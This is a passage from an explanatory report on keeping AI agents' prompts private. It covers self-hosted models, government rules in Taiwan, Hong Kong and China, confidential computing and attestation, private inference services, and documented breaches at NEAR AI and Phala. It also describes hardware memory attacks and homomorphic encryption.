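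The serving software keeps data too. vLLM can keep its prompt cache in a separate store that several servers share, and an administrator who deletes the logs but forgets this store may leave behind information derived from the prompts. vLLM also has to clear unused parts of memory when it moves cached computations between machines, so that data from one request doesn't leak into another. If someone finds a fault in such code, an organisation running the model locally has to install the update itself, whereas the provider does this for a hosted model.

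The command vLLM gives for starting Kimi K3 includes the option `--trust-remote-code`, which lets code that comes with a model run on the server, where it could read every prompt. The organisation should review that code, keep the approved copy and repeat the review when the model changes. It also has to control who can log in to the server, wipe the server's disks before disposal and watch for misuse by staff.

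An organisation that runs its own model also has to detect break-ins. The three providers in the Dragos study lost data for up to four months without knowing it, even though running models was their business. A company with one engineer and one server may do no better. It is a much less attractive target than a provider with thousands of customers, and a thief would get only the company's own prompts, but the thief may already be inside its network for some other reason.

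On-premise inference is a good choice for an organisation that already runs its own servers well and has data that no outside company may read. An organisation that has trouble keeping its existing systems updated may expose the data through its own mistakes instead of a provider's.

### Government rules that depend on where the model runs

Taiwan's cabinet approved draft guidelines on generative AI for government staff in August 2023. According to the Taipei Times (2023), officials may not give generative AI personal information or anything they are not authorised to publish, or ask it questions that could involve such information. As an exception, an agency with its own generative AI on a closed network may use it for queries, depending on the level of secrecy, after confirming that the environment is secure. The responsible official must still write classified documents without AI.

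In May 2023, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, said departments could prevent personal data breaches by using AI on local servers under their full control, with no internet connection (Taipei Times, 2023).

On this wording, a provider's promise to keep prompts in Taiwan would not be enough, because the exception depends on the network, not the country. An on-premise model whose agent can search the web would probably not qualify either. Practice may differ between agencies, since the Executive Yuan (2023), Taiwan's cabinet, told ministries to set rules for their own duties.

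Hong Kong's government supplies models to departments from a shared private cloud. It says the cloud supports over 60 bureaux and departments and more than 600 digital services, though not all of these use AI. Departments don't each need their own GPUs and specialists, but whoever administers the cloud may be able to read prompts from all of them.

Mainland China's guidelines for government use of AI also favour sharing, urging lower levels of government to use the systems of higher ones, according to the summary accompanying *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A town office that follows this advice keeps its residents' records within government but sends them to a higher authority that might not otherwise have received them.

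## Confidential computing: hiding prompts from the company that runs the model

An organisation that can't run a suitable model itself may want to hide its prompts from the company that runs the model. Confidential computing is meant to make this possible on rented hardware, without relying on the operator's promise not to look. The server decrypts a prompt only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to protect data during processing. An administrator who controls the rest of the server should see only encrypted data in the TEE's memory.

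An operator could falsely claim to use a TEE, so the client needs evidence. Remote attestation provides a signed hardware report that lets the client check which software a TEE is running before sending any data. Providers that combine TEEs with remote attestation usually call the service private inference.

The same check can protect the model's developer. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes hardware that unlocks a proprietary model only after attestation. In principle, a company such as Anthropic could then run its models on machines it doesn't own without exposing the weights.

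### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital's agent is about to send a patient's notes to a hosted model.

1. The provider's server starts a TEE, usually a protected virtual machine connected to a GPU with a similar protected mode. As the software loads, the hardware computes a measurement of it, which is a hash. Changing one line of the code changes the measurement.
2. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key stays in protected memory.
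3. The processor writes the measurement and a fingerprint of the public key into a report, then signs the report with a key that the chip maker has certified. The GPU signs a report of its own.
4. The hospital's client checks the signatures, confirms that debugging is off, and compares the measurement with the one published for code that somebody has reviewed. If anything doesn't match, the client sends nothing.
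5. The client and the TEE use the public key from the report to agree on a key for this session.
6. The client encrypts the notes with the session key. Gateways and load balancers can forward them but not read them. The software in the TEE decrypts the notes, runs the model and encrypts the answer, which the client then decrypts.

The report has to include the public key. Otherwise the operator could show the client a genuine report from a protected machine but give the client the key of an unprotected one.

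### What the hospital still has to trust

The hospital has to trust the chip maker to design the isolation properly and keep its signing keys safe. Anyone who obtains a valid signing key can produce a report for a TEE that doesn't exist.

It also has to trust the measured code. A program that copies every prompt to the operator's disk also has a valid measurement, so somebody has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the result matches. Few people do this. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Andrew Miller (2026) knows of only one professional audit of the software behind several of these services. That 2025 audit covered dstack, which both NEAR AI and Phala build on. Volunteers do most of the other reviewing.

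The client matters just as much, because an attestation report protects only those who check it. Phala's *Private Inference* tells developers who use OpenAI's Python library to change the service's address "and you're done". Those who need proof can save a receipt number from the response. OpenAI's library doesn't check attestation, so a developer who only changes the address can examine the evidence only after sending the notes, when a diagnosis may already have reached the wrong machine.

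Even encryption between the client and the TEE can have a gap, such as one Miller describes in Venice, which resells private inference. The key that the TEE uses to encrypt its answer travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites it every time. An insider or intruder at Venice could substitute another key and read the answers, which may repeat much of the prompt. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed this.

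Finally, the hospital has to consider everything the protected program writes out. The notes leave the TEE if the program puts them in a log or a crash report, or if the provider runs a web search for the model. The operator can also see which account sent a request, when, and roughly how long it was.

### Three services in use

Apple built Private Cloud Compute for requests that its phones and computers can't handle themselves. According to the company's 2024 description, a device encrypts its request only for servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log. The servers have no remote login for administrators and delete the request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, which makes it hard to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

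Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips, and the user's device checks the protected environment before connecting. Its first uses were features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of voice recordings. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Meta has a comparable system for AI features in WhatsApp.

Phala sells access to open-weight models through an API, so it is closer to what an organisation's own agent needs. It runs some models itself and routes requests for others to companies such as Tinfoil and Privatemode. For each route, Phala offers an attestation report for its gateway, a signed receipt, and a reference to the attested session on the machine that served the model.

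| | Apple | Google | Phala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Apple's chips | Google's chips | Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs |
| Models | Those behind Apple Intelligence | Gemini | Open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 |
| Who can send requests | Users of Apple devices | Users of certain Google features | Anyone with an API key |
| Who checks the attestation | The device's software | The device's software | The customer, if anyone |

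Apple's and Google's users get the check automatically, but the company that runs the server also writes the software that checks it. Apple partly addresses this by publishing its server software for outsiders to inspect. Phala's customers can use a client that someone else wrote, which makes the check stronger, but few do.

### Whether agents can use the leading models this way

No leading hosted agent model seems to be generally available through private inference in December 2026. OpenAI is closest to offering this. It introduced the idea at its developer conference on 29 September (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*), and Sam Altman announced on 25 November that a small group of customers was testing it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) reports that the product is in alpha and has no published price.

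Anthropic has published research on confidential inference. Its separate Enterprise Frontier Safeguards give customers control of stored prompts, but they don't stop Anthropic's servers from reading a prompt while the model processes it.

An organisation can keep its agent program and change the model. NEAR AI has announced a Mac app that connects Claude Code and Codex to its private models (the announcement is on the same site as its *Security Incident Report*, 2026). The organisation then has to accept that open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. It should also check the app's settings, because NEAR AI gives users credits for data they choose to share.

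One obstacle for large developers is abuse monitoring, which normally depends on reading prompts. OpenAI pairs private inference with Private Safety Processing, its automated system for detecting misuse. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on this, lists unsolved problems, including how to handle appeals, incidents and software updates.

Updates are awkward because each one changes the measurement. If clients accept new measurements automatically, the operator can deploy unreviewed code. If they don't, an urgent security fix cuts customers off until someone approves it. According to *Is private inference real yet?*, an independent scorecard of these services, when NEAR AI changes its code, the agent client Hermes won't connect until Hermes's maintainers have accepted the new version.

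### What it costs in speed

The protection slows models only slightly, at least by one provider's measurements. Phala reported an overhead of about 0.5% to 5% in production during 2025, when it processed up to 1.34 billion tokens in a day. Much of the extra work comes from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the GPU, so the overhead varies with the model and prompt length. Phala has an interest in reporting a low figure, but even a 10% overhead would be tolerable for most agents.

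### The break-in at NEAR AI

In November 2026 an intruder got inside the protected environment of an inference server at NEAR AI. The server's inference software, SGLang, had a flaw that let an outsider run code on the server. NEAR AI says the intruder could have observed requests on 8 November as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode, but does not say the intruder copied any.

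Miller traces the break-in to two faults. SGLang has an administrative function for updating a model's weights, which can run the data it receives as code. Operators are supposed to protect this function with a password, but NEAR AI's configuration didn't set one. NEAR AI's own proxy was supposed to block outside requests, but a bug let one through.

The TEE kept the host out, as designed, but the intruder's code was running inside it, where the prompts were readable. A client's attestation check would still have passed, because the hardware measures software as it loads and the server had loaded the expected version. Code that an intruder injects later doesn't change that measurement.

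The code was public, so reviewers had a chance to prevent this, but attackers could read it too. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, noted in August that the control functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It didn't find the flaw in the proxy or realise that one of the functions could run code.

The intruder also used the server to reach other systems. They downloaded account details for about 100 users and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents. Those agents were on an older deployment outside any TEE. NEAR AI revoked two customers' API keys that had been in logs. An organisation that buys private inference should ask which parts of the service run outside the TEE, since its agents' histories may be there.

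Flaws of this kind are not rare. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, lists six in SGLang, at least one of which lets someone run commands without logging in. Apple controls far more of its software, but its Private Cloud Compute has had a serious bug too. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in which a specially written file path could lead a program outside its intended folder. The researcher who found it received $150,000. Miller knows of no private inference provider with a reward programme that covers this kind of software, so outsiders have less reason to look for flaws there.

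### What failed at Phala

Phala's case is worse for its customers, because the protection they were paying for was not on. Phala appears to be one of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped after the Dragos study. Miller lists the three as "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, and OpenRouter links to an incident report from Phala among the providers' security announcements.

According to Miller's account of Phala's incident report, the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. The attacker reached a server running in a developer bypass mode, which removed the TEE's protection. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. OpenRouter had been sending Phala about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until the traffic ended on 11 November.

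Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems with production traffic passing through software left in bypass mode. All of Phala's own models also fail the scorecard's item for backdoors and debugging paths. The scorecard's daily automatic checks don't cover that item, so a customer who saw only that the cryptographic checks had passed could have missed the problem. A client needs to reject developer modes explicitly.

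An attacker can also get around the hardware by changing what runs inside the TEE, where encrypted secrets such as database passwords are decrypted. In an earlier incident, on 1 June, an attacker used a bug in Phala's management interface to add a startup script to other customers' protected virtual machines, according to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026). Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) warns that the script may have read environment variables after the machines decrypted them, and tells affected customers to replace any secrets stored there.

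### Physical attacks

NEAR AI and Phala can fix their own mistakes but not flaws in the processors. In 2025 and 2026 researchers showed that someone who can open a server can defeat the protections of Intel's and AMD's TEEs. The attacker inserts a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The memory stays encrypted, but the board can record or interfere with the encrypted data in ways the processor doesn't detect.

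| Attack | Type of memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4, an older type | Extracted keys that sign Intel attestation reports, and forged reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Changed which data the processor read from memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5, the type in current servers | Extracted secrets, including attestation keys, from newer Intel and AMD systems |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Read a protected machine's memory and altered its measurement |

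The DDRop attack requires a board that costs less than $200, brief access to the machine and prior control of its software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). It exploits a design trade-off in large servers, where memory is encrypted but the processor doesn't check that it holds the latest value. The attacker makes the memory discard an update, so the processor uses old data. On Intel's system, the researchers used this to give a machine they controlled the measurement of a trusted one. They showed two of their other results, including reading a victim's memory, only in Intel's default memory-protection mode and not in its other mode.

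Forged reports are the more worrying result for customers. Reading memory exposes the prompts on one server, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key could pass off an ordinary computer as a TEE until the chip maker revokes the key.

Phala reacted to WireTap in September 2025 by abandoning SGX, Intel's older technology, and announcing a move to Intel's newer TDX and NVIDIA's protected GPUs (Phala, 2025). TEE.fail, published the next month, also worked against TDX. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix.

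The chip makers' position is reasonable for a processor in a guarded building, but it leaves customers exposed to the operator, who can open the server and is the party they wanted not to have to trust. The risk depends on who runs the machine. At a large cloud company, an attacker would need both software control and physical access, usually past guards and cameras, and few employees have both. At a small host, one person may have both. Attestation normally identifies the chip and the code but not the building, so customers still need to know who operates the hardware.

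### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware or its operator with the contents of a prompt. It lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. For example, the server could subtract Alice's encrypted rent of $1,000 from her encrypted balance of $1,234 and return an encrypted $234, without having the key. A language model's calculations are largely additions and multiplications, so the same method can work in principle, but each operation takes far longer on encrypted numbers. *OpenPcc* (2026) puts the speed of one such system, THOR, at about 0.2 tokens per second on a GPU. At that rate, the 20,000 output tokens of a typical 40-request agent task would take almost 28 hours, not counting the time to read the input. This estimate is optimistic because THOR was tested on BERT, a 2018 model thousands of times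 smaller than the best open-weight models.
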